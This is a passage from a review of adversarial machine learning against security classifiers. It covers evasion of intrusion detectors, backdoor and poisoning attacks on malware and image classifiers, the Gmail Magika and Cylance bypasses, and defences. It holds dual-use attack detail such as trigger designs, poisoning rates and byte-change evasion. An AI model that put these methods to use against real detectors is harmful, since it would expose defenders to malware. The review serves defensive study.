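*Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2021) tests detectors against attacks that use altered recordings of real scans. The main target is Kitsune, which uses small neural networks trained to reproduce normal traffic and flags traffic that they reproduce poorly.

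The attacker in this study never saw the detector or its verdicts, but did need a sample of harmless traffic from the network. A generative adversarial network used the sample to find a feature list f* that looked harmless and was close to the features of the original scan. A search program then looked for altered traffic t that came as close as possible to it:

minimise over t: distance(E(t), f*)

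where E is the attacker's version of the program that extracts features. The search could change the timing of the original packets and insert extra ones, but it could not delete or reorder any. It could add at most one packet for every two in the original and make the scan at most five times as long.

The table shows the share of previously detected malicious packets that Kitsune no longer flagged. The second recording comes from Mirai, malware that scans for vulnerable devices such as cameras.

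| Share of Kitsune's features the attacker knew | Port scan | Mirai scan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6% | 83.5% |
| Half | 72.7% | 98.8% |
| Three quarters | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| All | 97.7% | 99.4% |

Kitsune's features are published, so an attacker could plausibly know all of them. Even without optimisation, spreading out the Mirai packets at random evaded Kitsune 63% of the time.

Han and colleagues also checked that the altered scans still worked. They replayed the altered port scan in a test network, and its 4,810 probes found the same three open ports as the original. The scan took 26.89 seconds instead of 6.55, but it still sent about 179 probes per second, so a simple limit on the number of ports per source would probably have caught it.

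Even at a 97.7% evasion rate, the detector would still have flagged up to about 60 of the 2,569 malicious packets in the test, so the scan could still be detected.

Han and colleagues tested other detectors on the Mirai scan and concluded that traditional methods were more robust than deep neural networks. Their results support this conclusion only for Kitsune's network when it uses Kitsune's features. In the table, "packet features" are those Kitsune uses, and "connection features" summarise whole connections.

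| Classifier | Neural network? | Evasion with packet features | Evasion with connection features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune's network | Yes | 99% | 39% |
| Multilayer network | Yes | 45% | 39% |
| Logistic regression | No | 55% | 41% |
| Decision tree | No | 60% | 31% |
| Support vector machine | No | 40% | 85% |
| Isolation forest | No | 34% | 37% |

The multilayer network did about as well as the non-neural methods, and the support vector machine did worst of all with connection features. The choice of features therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the classifier is a neural network.

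The earlier studies differ in what they attacked and how close they came to a real scan.

| Study | Attack traffic | What the attack produced |
|---|---|---|
| Wang | Several types, including scans, but the reported drop is for denial of service | Altered feature lists |
| Zhang and colleagues | Seven types, with no separate class for scans | Altered feature lists within limits |
| Chernikova and Oprea | Botnet traffic | Connection records that real traffic could produce |
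| Zou and colleagues | False address information | Packets |
| Han and colleagues | Port scans, Mirai scans and four other types | Packets, replayed in a test network |

### An attacker who learns from a live detector

The altered recordings were computed in advance and did not adapt to the detector's output. In *Adversarial RL for Port-Scan Evasion*, North, Kaluskar and colleagues (2026) tested an attacker who sends one probe at a time and learns from the detector's output after each one. They ran three detectors on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Two were neural networks, one convolutional and the other a simple network with four small hidden layers. The third, XGBoost, combined up to 500 decision trees.

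All three detectors used 154 features. The features described each connection and summarised its source's recent activity over windows of 3, 5, 10, 30 and 60 seconds, including the number of connections, the share that failed and the port entropy. The researchers trained the detectors on TON_IoT, a public dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, and tested them on a live scan of 1,000 ports by a standard tool.

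| Detector | F1 for scans on stored data | Live scan detected | Connections classified per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1.000 | 99.8% | 10.7 |
| Convolutional network | 1.000 | 98.0% | 23.1 |
| Simple network | 0.990 | 91.1% | 24.4 |

The scores on stored data are probably too high. Consecutive connections from one source have overlapping windows and therefore nearly identical features. North and colleagues split the records at random, so near-copies of some training records ended up in the test data. Keeping related records together would have avoided this but might have left whole types of attack out of the training or test data. The researchers treat the stored-data scores as an upper limit and the live results as more trustworthy. They did not report how often the live detectors flagged harmless traffic.

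The attacker was a reinforcement learning program. For each probe it chose one of 1,250 combinations of delay, packet type and packet size, with delays between 0.1 and 5 seconds. If the detector classified the probe as normal, the program received the reward

r = 1 − d/5

where d is the delay in seconds. It lost one point if the detector classified the probe as a scan, and received nothing for any other class. A probe that passed after one second earned 0.8 points, and one that passed after five seconds earned nothing, so the program had no reason simply to wait as long as possible.

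Each training run consisted of 10,000 probes, which take between 17 minutes and 14 hours depending on the delays. The detector did not change during the run. The researchers repeated each experiment with three different random seeds and measured evasion, the share of probes classified as normal, over the last 1,000 probes.

They also varied how many of the detector's features the program could access. It had access to none in what they call the black-box setting, the 20 most important in the gray-box setting, and all 154 in the white-box setting. Other researchers use these terms differently. Here the program never had access to the detector's weights, even in the white-box setting, and it received the verdict on every probe in all three settings.

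| Detector | No features visible | 20 features visible | All features visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.9% | 61.9% | 76.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.3% | 84.9% | 98.1% |
| Simple network | 97.6% | 96.3% | 98.3% |

The simple network was the easiest to evade, although it caught 91.1% of the ordinary scan. XGBoost had the best detection rate on the ordinary scan but missed most of the adapted probes.

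Access to more features helped the attacking program against the convolutional network but not against XGBoost. Because the program could have learned to ignore the extra features, the XGBoost result means that it failed to find the best strategy in 10,000 probes. The three runs against XGBoost with 20 visible features also varied widely, reaching 84.2%, 63.7% and 37.8%. A variant of the learning method designed to correct overestimated rewards reached only 46.2% with the seed that had given 84.2%.

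In the tests without visible features, the program made exactly the same choices against all three detectors with two of the three seeds. The researchers traced this to the shared seeds and the particular learning method. Much the same sequence of probes therefore evaded all three detectors, and the results don't show that the program found a separate weakness in each.

A much simpler learner did at least as well. It ignored the features and kept only a running average of the reward for each of the 1,250 combinations. In a run with one random seed, it evaded XGBoost 97.4% of the time, the convolutional network 99.8% and the simple network 98.1%. An attacker therefore does not need a neural network to find settings that these detectors miss.

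The attacking program may have needed almost no learning to evade the simple network. Its first probe in an episode (a series of 20 probes) passed as normal in 95.8 to 97.7% of episodes, although about 19% of its choices over a whole run were random. If those percentages cover all episodes, at least 78% of the random first probes must have passed, even if all the non-random ones did. North and colleagues did not report a test with purely random settings, which would show how much the learning added.

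### Who sees the verdict

All these learners depended on receiving the detector's verdict on every probe. A real intrusion detector normally sends its alarms to the defender. Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, identify three situations in which an attacker could observe the verdicts:

- The detector automatically blocks traffic that it flags, so the attacker can see which connections get through.
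- The attacker has broken into the detector's logs or its control console.
- The detector is a commercial product, and the attacker has bought a copy to practise on.

Zhang and colleagues' attacker inferred the detector's verdict from whether the target replied. In a port scan, a missing reply is ambiguous, because the detector may have blocked the probe or a firewall may have dropped it for an unrelated reason. Experimenting is also harder if the defender blocks the source address as well as the individual probe, because the attacker then can't keep testing from that address.

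Each query also gives the defender another chance to notice the attacker. Apruzzese and colleagues expect a rational attacker to send few queries and spread them over days or weeks. North and colleagues used 10,000 queries per run, whereas a reinforcement learning attack on botnet detectors described by Apruzzese and colleagues needed only dozens and succeeded in almost 80% of cases. The review *Adversarial Challenges in Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2024) also considers access to the target's verdicts unlikely in real networks and notes that many black-box attacks depend on it.

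North and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say that their results apply best to long periods of reconnaissance or to an attacker who can query a similar system. Such an attacker would learn a strategy on the similar system and then use it on the real target. The researchers tested this in five cases, with 500 probes in each.

| Learned on | Used on | Visible features | Evasion |
|---|---|---|---|
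| XGBoost | Convolutional network | None | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | Convolutional network | 20 | 99.8% |
| XGBoost | Convolutional network | All | 96.8% |
| Convolutional network | XGBoost | All | 65.0% |
| Simple network | XGBoost | 20 | 0.4% |

The strategy that almost never worked had evaded the simple network about 96% of the time. It may have failed partly because the 20 most important features differ between detectors, so the program received unfamiliar inputs. But the strategy learned on XGBoost with 20 visible features faced the same problem and still succeeded. An attacker who does not know what kind of detector the target uses therefore can't predict whether a rehearsed strategy will work. All three detectors learned from the same data and features, which probably made transfer easier than it would be between two organisations' systems.

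Apruzzese and colleagues consider an attack most realistic if the attacker alters real traffic, knows only some of the features, cannot see the detector's verdicts and has no access to the training data. The port-scan results of Han and colleagues come closest. Their attacker got 73% of packets past Kitsune when it knew half the features and 36% when it knew none. In both cases, hundreds of the scan's packets would still have raised alarms.

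The same distinction between packets and whole scans applies to North and colleagues' results. At a 98.3% evasion rate, the detector would still flag about 17 of 1,000 probes. If it also wrongly flagged 1% of harmless connections, those 17 alarms might be hard to notice among the false ones. But if the defender counts alarms by source address, 17 from a single source would stand out.

### Evading a detector without learning about the ports

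A probe is useful to an attacker only if open and closed ports respond differently to it. In the most common type of scan, for example, an open port accepts the connection request and a closed port refuses it. The learning program's reward depended only on the verdict and the delay, not on whether the probe was useful.

North and colleagues examined the replies to 32,500 probes of five kinds. Four kinds drew different replies depending on the state of the port. The fifth drew the same reply in all 5,940 cases, so the attacker learned nothing about the ports from it. These replies came from the transfer tests and three additional runs, not the main experiment, and the researchers checked only one of them directly against the target machine.

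Some of the highest evasion rates relied heavily on useless probes. In the run that the researchers examined in detail, the program that could see all the features sent the convolutional network useless probes 72% of the time. At most 28% of its probes could have both evaded the detector and revealed anything, although the average evasion rate for that setting was 98.1%. The simpler learner also preferred the useless probe against the convolutional network, so its 99.8% evasion rate is weak evidence of how well someone could scan a network.

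Against XGBoost, making features visible to the program led it to choose the useless probe more often than when it saw none, and the detector caught more of its probes. The useless probe made up 73% of the program's choices with 20 visible features and 61% with all of them.

The program that saw no features is the more serious threat. About 96% of its probes could distinguish open ports from closed ones. In the run examined in detail, it evaded XGBoost 90.7% of the time and the simple network 99.2% of the time. Even if every useless probe evaded detection, about 87% of its probes against XGBoost and 95% against the simple network were both useful and undetected. An attacker who somehow received the verdicts could therefore have carried out most of a working scan undetected by these classifiers, without knowing any of their features.

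## Corrupting the training data

Poisoning attacks interfere with a classifier's training. Malware classifiers are especially exposed because companies have to retrain them often as malware changes, and much of the new training data comes from strangers.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how an outsider's files usually reach the training data. Anyone can submit a file to a public scanning platform, which runs a pool of antivirus engines on it and labels it according to their verdicts. Security companies then acquire the labelled files. These companies need tens to hundreds of millions of samples, far too many for people to inspect. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports that antivirus companies also collect files from millions of customers' computers. An outsider can therefore place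 files in the training data but usually can't choose their labels.

Some poisoning attacks make a classifier worse overall. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) mentions an early case in which Chung and Mok caused a system that wrote its own attack signatures to produce ones that matched harmless traffic. The owner will probably notice this kind of attack, because the system starts to fail on ordinary data.

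A backdoor is harder to notice. If F is the classifier that clean training would have produced and F′ is the poisoned one, the attacker wants

F′(x) = F(x) for ordinary inputs x

F′(x + trigger) = the class the attacker has chosen

The one-neuron port-scan detector from the first section shows how both conditions can hold at once. It gave a scanning source a score of 1.3 and flagged any score above zero. Suppose it has a third feature, which is 1 when an unusual pattern of packets is present and 0 otherwise, and poisoned training has given this feature a weight of −2. Ordinary traffic lacks the pattern, so its scores stay the same, and testing the detector on it would never reveal the third weight. Adding the pattern to the scan lowers its score to 1.3 − 2 = −0.7, so the detector no longer flags it.

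### Mislabelled malware

An attacker who can fool the labelling tool gets false labels into the training data without controlling the labelling process. Košťál and Jureček (2026) simulated this in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*. They first ran several attack programs on Windows malware and collected 44,347 altered files, sorted by malware family. They measured evasion with EMBER, a public classifier that combines many decision trees and is not a neural network.

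Košťál and Jureček's headline evasion rate of 98.35% covers only the 18,750 files that EMBER detected before alteration, of which it missed 18,441 afterwards. Across the whole collection, EMBER missed 92.5% of the files after alteration, up from 57.9% before. The researchers did not check that the altered programs still worked.

Researchers trained new classifiers with EMBER's features and design on other data. A classifier trained on clean data missed 26.1% of the altered malware. When 0.5% of the training data was altered malware labelled as harmless, the resulting classifier missed 92.8%. Its F1 score on ordinary files stayed at 0.9960, so a routine test would not have revealed the problem.

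This result assumes that every added file fooled the labelling tool. When at most a tenth of the added files had false labels, the altered malware generally became easier to detect, because the correctly labelled files served as adversarial training. When a fifth or more had false labels, evasion rose at every level of poisoning tested.

The attack used no deliberate trigger, but the effect resembles a backdoor. The poison and the test files came from the same attack programs, so the classifier probably learned to treat the traces those programs leave as signs of harmless software. The poisoning might help malware altered in another way much less. The training data was also narrow. A classifier trained on the clean data detected only 27.5% of the malware in the researchers' second collection, which they had sorted by type instead of family.

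The experiment included no neural network, so it doesn't show how much poisoned training data would be needed to compromise one. Neural networks also learn from whatever labels they are given, so the same kind of attack is possible in principle, but the figures could be quite different.

### Stickers and sunglasses

Gu and colleagues introduced backdoors in neural networks, assuming an attacker with much more control. The victim pays a malicious supplier to train a network, or downloads one that the supplier has already trained. The supplier adds falsely labeled images that contain a trigger to the training data.

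In their best-known experiment, the trigger was a sticker about the size of a Post-it note on a traffic sign. Three backdoored networks classified 90 to 94% of stop signs with a sticker as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on ordinary signs was 87 to 90%, compared with 90% for a clean network. The researchers also put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, and a backdoored network classified a photo of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

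Some neurons in the backdoored networks responded only to the trigger, and they survived partial retraining. When Gu and colleagues retrained the last layers of a backdoored network on clean images of Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary signs and 61.6% on signs with the trigger. In a clean network retrained the same way, the trigger lowered accuracy by only 2.5 percentage points.

*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to face recognition and assumed a weaker attacker, who knows neither the network nor the rest of the training data. This attacker only has to insert a few falsely labelled photos, which a dishonest employee on the data collection team could do. The network learned to recognise 1,283 people from about 600,000 images.

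Adding five slightly varied copies of one person's photo to the training data, labelled with someone else's name, was enough to make the network accept that photo as the other person in all ten repetitions. The attacker needed 57 photos of various people with a certain pair of glasses added to let anyone wearing those glasses pass as the target, and this succeeded about 90% of the time. The network's accuracy on ordinary photos hardly changed, and other glasses did not fool it. The glasses can be an ordinary pair from a shop, unlike the printed frames of Sharif and colleagues.

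The training set has 600,000 photos but only about 470 per person on average, so the five poisoned photos in the first attack would make up about 1% of the photos under the target's name, and the 57 in the second would make up 11%. Someone who reviewed one person's photos would have a fair chance of noticing 57 strangers in the same glasses. To make the glasses harder to notice, Chen and colleagues blended them into the training photos at 20% opacity, and some patterns still worked.

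Real glasses were less reliable. Five people wore them in front of a camera, and the poisoned images for each person's test included real photos of the other four. With sunglasses and 40 poisoned images, two of the five fooled the network in every photo. The other three failed in some photos even with 200 poisoned images.

### Backdoors with correct labels

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a 2025 survey, calls poison with false labels "dirty-label" and poison with correct labels "clean-label". An attacker who submits files to a scanning platform usually has to use clean-label poison, because antivirus engines assign the labels. The attacker puts a trigger into harmless programs, the engines correctly label them harmless, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with harmless software. Later the attacker puts the same trigger into malware so that the classifier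 will label it harmless.

Severi and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a tree model and a four-layer neural network, each trained on 600,000 Windows programs. The poison was 6,000 harmless programs, equal to 1% of the training set, that carried a trigger made of chosen values for influential features. If the attacker could set any feature, a trigger of eight features got more than 97% of previously detected malware past the tree model. The neural network was harder to corrupt, and it took a trigger of 32 features to get about 95% past it.

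Only 17 features were practical to set in real programs. With a conspicuous trigger made from these, 41% of the malware evaded the tree model and 59% evaded the neural network, so the network was no longer the more resistant model. With a trigger designed to blend in with ordinary software, 17% evaded the tree model and 15% evaded the network. Of the real malware files to which the trigger could be added, 61 to 66% stayed malicious when run.

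Correct labels weaken a backdoor because the classifier can usually learn them from features other than the trigger. A text editor, for example, already looks harmless without it. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed this by reversing the usual evasion attack. They altered harmless programs until the current detector flagged them as suspicious, and then added the trigger. During retraining, the trigger was the most consistent sign that these files were harmless.

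The attacks targeted MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and MalConvGCG, a later version for longer files. With 320 poisoned files, 1% of the training data, a trigger alone got 5% of malware past MalConv. The two versions of the new method raised this to 65% and 73% on average, although results varied widely between runs. The method got only about 14% of malware past MalConvGCG, but this rose to over 99% when the researchers combined it with a more elaborate trigger from earlier work.

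The attacker needs the current detector's scores. The search tries about 1,000 variants of each program, so 320 programs take about 320,000 queries. Xin and colleagues checked that the altered files were still valid Windows programs but did not run them.

Intrusion detectors learn from recorded traffic. *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths* (2026) describes a backdoor attack on these detectors in which the attacker adds triggers and false labels by uploading a poisoned dataset to a public site or bribing a labelling service. Public datasets are an attractive target because many published port-scan detectors were trained on the same one, CICIDS2017.

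Chathoth and Lee's *PCAP-Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack that needs no false labels. The attacker controls a device whose harmless traffic ends up in the training data, knows which features the detector uses, and adds packets that shift those features. The attacker later adds similar packets to malicious traffic as a trigger. With 2% of the training data poisoned, neural detectors let through 72 to 98% of malicious traffic with the trigger in most tests, but only 39% for the Mirai malware. The simpler method of relabelling attacks as harmless required false labels on 15 to 80% of the data, though the researchers held it to a stricter goal of 100% success. They did not test port scans.

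### Checking labels, data, models and sources

The right countermeasure depends on what the attacker controls.

| Study | What the attacker must control | Labels of the poison |
|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | The training process, or a network the victim downloads | False |
| Chen and colleagues | A few training photos and their labels | False |
| Košťál and Jureček | Malware that also fools the labelling tool | False |
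| Severi and colleagues | Submitted harmless programs; knowledge of the features | Correct |
| Xin and colleagues | Submitted harmless programs; access to the detector's scores | Correct |
| Chathoth and Lee | One device's recorded traffic; knowledge of the features | Correct |

Companies can defend against false labels by checking them. A second person could compare new photos with older ones of the same employee, and several unrelated tools could label each file, so that an attacker has to fool all of them. In tests by Košťál and Jureček, a small share of false labels did no harm, which suggests that such checks don't have to be perfect.

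These checks do little to catch poisoned files that are correctly labeled. Xin and colleagues submitted 200 of their poisoned programs to VirusTotal, a service that runs dozens of antivirus engines. The files averaged about 0.5 detections each, and only 1% reached the five detections needed for a malware label.

A defender can also search the training data for unusual examples. Severi and colleagues used an isolation forest, which flags examples that are easy to separate from the rest. It removed all 6,000 programs with a conspicuous trigger, along with 11,000 to 15,000 clean ones, and the retrained classifiers again caught over 99% of the malware with the trigger. When the trigger blended in, the filter found only about 200 of the 6,000.

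In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern with tree models and altered feature lists. The filter caught nearly all of the poison that used the crudest triggers but only 1 to 29% of the poison that used two subtler ones. If the defender left that poison in, 79 to 99% of the malware with the trigger evaded detection. However, the attacker had to poison harmless programs that resembled malware. When the attacker chose programs at random from the newer of the two datasets, no trigger succeeded more than about 17% of the time.

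Other methods examine the trained network. One, Neural Cleanse, searches for the smallest change that would push any input into a given class, on the theory that a backdoor makes this change unusually small. It was designed for image recognition with many classes, while a malware classifier has only two.

Another method trains a second classifier to tell backdoored models from clean ones. When Yang and colleagues tested it on a backdoor designed by Severi and colleagues, it ranked a backdoored model as more suspicious than a clean one about 92% of the time. Yang and colleagues then designed a trigger that works only on one author's malware, since that author has little reason to protect competitors' malware. They report that neither method reliably detected this backdoor.

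Repairing a network is difficult too. Xin and colleagues removed the neurons that ordinary files activated least and retrained the rest, but this lowered the success rate of one MalConv backdoor only from 95% to 89%.

These failures make it more important to know where the data came from. A checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether a downloaded dataset or network matches the one its publisher released, but it doesn't protect against a malicious publisher. Records of who supplied each example let a defender limit any one source's share and remove everything from a source that turns out to be malicious. In Chathoth and Lee's main tests, all the poisoned data came from one device, so excluding that device would have removed it. But on a platform open to everyone, an attacker could spread 320 files over many accounts.

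## Attacks on products in use and the effort real attackers spend

Most of the experiments so far attacked classifiers that researchers had trained themselves. A product in use combines its classifier with other checks, and an attacker has to defeat or bypass all of them. Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind bypassed some of the malware scanners in Gmail.

### How a file reached the wrong scanner in Gmail

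Thorough malware scanners are too slow and expensive to run on every attachment. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes the three steps Gmail uses instead. First, a fast check looks for signatures of known malware. If it finds none, classifiers identify the attachment's file type, such as PDF or Windows program. The file then goes to a scanner that specialises in that type.

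One of the file-type classifiers is Magika, a neural network that Google also publishes as open-source software. Google reported that Magika's greater accuracy let specialised document scanners examine 11% more files than they did under the earlier rules.

Magika does not look for malware, but its mistakes can let malware through. Suppose the right scanner catches a share s of malicious files, a wrong scanner catches a share w, and the attacker misleads the router with probability m. The share of malicious files caught is then

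(1 − m) · s + m · w

With invented values of 99% for s, 5% for w and 90% for m, Gmail would catch 14.4% of the files. Replacing the right scanner with a perfect one would raise this only to 14.5%, because only 10% of the files would reach it. In the voice systems described earlier, the second classifier made the attack harder because a fake had to pass both, but with a router, one mistake is enough to keep a file from reaching the right scanner.

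Few outsiders know the weights of a commercial classifier, but Gmail was using the version of Magika that Google had published, so Nasr and colleagues could compute its gradient. They adapted a search method designed for attacking language models. It uses the gradient to find the bytes that most affect the classifier's answer, tries replacement values for them, keeps the best one and repeats.

The researchers first tested the attack on 1,130 files, ten of each type that Magika then recognised. When the attack could change any byte, changing five was enough to mislead the network in 90% of cases. Because many such changes would damage the file, they then restricted the attack to bytes that can be altered without harm, such as those in comments, and tried it on seven common formats, including PDF, ZIP and Word documents. With 13 changed bytes, it misled Magika in 90% of cases, and with more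 changes it always succeeded. They confirmed that malicious files still worked after the changes, but only for the subset used in their demonstration, not for all seven formats.

An attacker has to do more than mislead Magika to get malware through Gmail. With the Gmail team's permission, the researchers altered a malicious PDF and successfully sent it to a second account they controlled. They had picked a PDF that popular antivirus scanners did not detect, so that the signature check would not stop it, and they had to fool older file-type tools that use fixed rules. The file also could not keep its .pdf extension, because Gmail appeared to send any file named as a PDF to the PDF scanner, regardless of Magika's output.

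The missing extension made the attack less useful. The file opened normally on one version of Linux, but on other systems the attacker might have to persuade the recipient to rename it. One delivered file proves that the attack could get through Gmail, but it is not enough to estimate a success rate for Gmail as a whole, and the 90% figure applies only to Magika.

### Repairing the router

The simplest fix was to train a new copy of Magika and keep its weights private. An attacker would then have to train a substitute model, or surrogate, and use it to work out which bytes to change. In tests, files with ten bytes changed to fool one surrogate also fooled the private copy 35% of the time, compared with about 90% when the attacker had its actual weights. But an attacker can train more surrogates with the published code and similar data, then look for changes that fool all of them. With enough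 surrogates, the attack worked almost as well as it had with the private copy's weights.

Nasr and colleagues also tried giving the private network a different structure, or having it read slightly different parts of each file. Both changes made a single surrogate much less useful, but attackers could again overcome this by training many varied ones. When attackers didn't know which parts of the file the network read, large groups of surrogates raised the success rate above 90%. Attackers needed less computing if they first sent test files to find out roughly which parts it read.

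Adversarial training did not solve the problem either. Adding files with up to ten changed bytes to the training set lowered accuracy on ordinary files from 99% to 97%, which means 20,000 more mistakes per million files. Adding files with up to 15 changed bytes lowered it below 90%. An attacker who changed more bytes than the training allowed for still succeeded nearly every time.

Another method altered the public network instead of the private one. Transfer works best when two networks have similar gradients, so the researchers retrained the public version to minimise

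classification loss + λ · similarity of the two networks' gradients

where λ sets how much the second term counts. The public network stayed accurate, and attacks computed on it transferred less well. However, an attacker who knew about the method could apply it to further surrogates and recover much of the lost success.

The fix Google adopted scrambles the input with a secret key. It uses part of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that mixes data in repeated rounds. The program splits the selected bytes into blocks of 16 and applies one AES round to each before passing them to the network, which learns to recognise file types from the scrambled bytes. An attacker without the key cannot reproduce the network's input, so a surrogate trained with a different key poorly predicts how the network will respond. Extra rounds hid the data better but also hid the patterns the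 network needs, so its accuracy fell sharply.

The researchers tested this defence against an attacker with 512 surrogates, each trained with a different key. Changing 50 bytes misled the private network only about 20% of the time. Scrambling took less than a microsecond per file. Google put the new version into Gmail, and Nasr and colleagues report that none of their attacks still works on the deployed system.

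Scrambling explains only part of the improvement from 90% at 13 bytes to 20% at 50 bytes, because the first attacker had the target's weights and the second did not. An attacker could also change more than 50 bytes. Nasr and colleagues found that most common binary formats have room for more than 1,000 harmless changes near the beginning, and even random changes misled the repaired network when there were enough of them. Someone who stole the key or sent Gmail a very large number of test files might also succeed. The researchers aimed only to stop Magika from being the easiest part of the system to attack.

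### Commercial antivirus products

Attackers can also learn how a product works by buying it. In 2019, two researchers at Skylight Cyber, an Australian security company, bought a copy of the antivirus program CylancePROTECT and worked out how it scored files, according to Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019). CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) confirms that the target was a neural network. Cylance had set up the product to treat certain harmless programs as safe, apparently to avoid false alarms.

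The researchers copied text from one trusted program and added it to malicious files without altering the files' code. The product scored files from −1,000, the most malicious, to 1,000. The added text moved WannaCry, the ransomware that disrupted hospitals in 2017, from −1,000 to 545. The researchers tested ten common malicious programs and 384 other malicious files, and about 84% of the files got past the product. The product also failed to stop malicious files when the researchers ran them on a virtual machine.

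Cylance disputed that this was a "universal bypass", SC Media reported, and in its own tests the attack succeeded 50% of the time. The CERT Coordination Center judged that the attack took little effort at either success rate, because an attacker could reuse the same text without rewriting any malware.

Cylance issued a patch three days after the researchers published their findings. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model so that a few features could not dominate the score, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. CERT expected the remaining features to leave attackers enough room for similar tricks, but it based this on attacks on other neural networks, not on a test of the patched product.

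*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) suggests that antivirus verdicts often depend on very little of a file. The researchers tested 11 antivirus products without access to their inner workings. Their system, AVHunter, changed parts of malicious files and checked whether each product still flagged them. For about 93% of the files, the verdict depended on fewer than 20 bytes. AVHunter took an average of 67 queries and 1.9 seconds per file to find them.

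The researchers then trained a neural network for each product to predict where the critical bytes were in other files. Changes guided by these predictions evaded the products 84% of the time on average. Over seven months, the networks' agreement with the products' verdicts fell by only about 1.6%.

The attacker in this study used neural networks as tools. The products under attack combine signatures, cloud services, behaviour monitoring and sometimes machine learning, so the 84% figure does not measure success against neural networks. In 97% of the files that allowed a comparison, the critical bytes overlapped with the signatures that ClamAV, an open-source scanner, had matched. Hand-written signatures can therefore be at least as fragile as a neural network. The study covered only static scanning, which examines a file without running it, so a product might still catch the altered program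 by its behaviour.

### What "little effort" means

Researchers often describe attacks as cheap, but they measure different costs.

| Measure | Example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changed bytes | 13 bytes to mislead Magika in 90% of cases | How the attacker learned the weights and found bytes that were safe to change |
| Added features | About 13 per Android app in one of Grosse and colleagues' tests | Whether a real program can have those features, and how hard it is to add them |
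| Queries | 67 per file for AVHunter | Time, skill and the risk of discovery |
| Computing | 512 surrogates in the test of the repaired Magika | Collecting data, writing code and failed attempts |
| Money | $0.22 to print Sharif and colleagues' eyeglass frames | The researchers' labour and equipment |
| Expertise | One person working alone for up to 12 days in an evasion contest | Luck, and knowledge gained beforehand |

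The number of changed bytes is useful for comparing defences, but it is a poor measure of an attacker's effort. Thirteen bytes are 0.0004% of a three-megabyte file and 0.8% of the 1,536 bytes that Magika reads. Neither percentage can be used to estimate how long the attack will take, a limitation that Nasr and colleagues acknowledge.

How freely an attacker can query a target depends on where it runs. AVHunter made about 35 queries a second, and an attacker who owns a copy of an antivirus program can repeat such tests without alerting a victim, but a bank that checks callers' voices may allow only a few attempts. The total effort also grows with the number of files. At 67 queries each, probing the roughly 120,000 malicious files in AVHunter's dataset once would take about eight million queries.

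Query counts can understate how much work an attack takes. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2021 contest in which participants altered ten phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. The pages had to get past seven machine-learning detectors while still looking the same. Contestants could see the detectors' scores but not how they worked, so the results are not specific to neural networks. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors, and the organisers ranked them by how few queries they had used.

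| Place | Queries | Day of the last submission | How the team worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 320 | 42 | Two people with expert knowledge of web pages |
| Second | 343 | 41 | Not published |
| Third | 608 | 12 | One person with expert knowledge of web pages |
| Fourth | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated |

The winners used the fewest queries but finished 30 days after the person in third place. That gap overstates how long they worked, because they waited to see how others did and made their first submission on day 31. The fourth team used about 31 times as many queries as the winners but probably less human effort. Internal tests before the contest suggested that a perfect score would take "a few days of intense effort", according to CUJO AI's *MLSEC 2021 Anti-phishing Evasion Track*.

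Research papers rarely measure the effort attackers spend. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) report in the slides for a talk on their study that, of 88 papers on attacks and defences, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human effort.

It also matters how often the attacker can reuse the work. If developing an attack takes F hours and applying it takes c hours per file, the average cost for N files is

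F / N + c

Suppose an attack method takes 80 hours to develop and one minute to apply to each file. Disguising a single file then takes just over 80 hours, but disguising 10,000 takes an average of about a minute and a half each. If the defender blocks the method after 100 files, the average is 49 minutes. The Cylance bypass followed this pattern. Two specialists had to take the product apart to find it, but using it then took "little effort", because anyone who knew which text to add could disguise a file almost instantly until the patch arrived.

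In a 2022 discussion quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, similarly argued that computing an adversarial example takes less effort than building a tool that produces many different attacks with no common trace for the defender to recognise. Berlin bet that Sophos would block most published attacks within hours if someone used them on a large scale. This was a vendor's prediction about its own product, not a test result. It also applies less to an attacker with a single target, who may need only one file to get through.

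### The argument that simpler methods are enough

Before the Cylance bypass, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), a group mostly from Google, had questioned whether attackers needed adversarial examples at all. Their paper, *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined the assumptions behind research on defences. In most of the papers they surveyed, the attacker receives an input chosen at random and can change it only slightly. They looked for a real product whose attackers would have to make changes that no human could notice, and found no compelling example.

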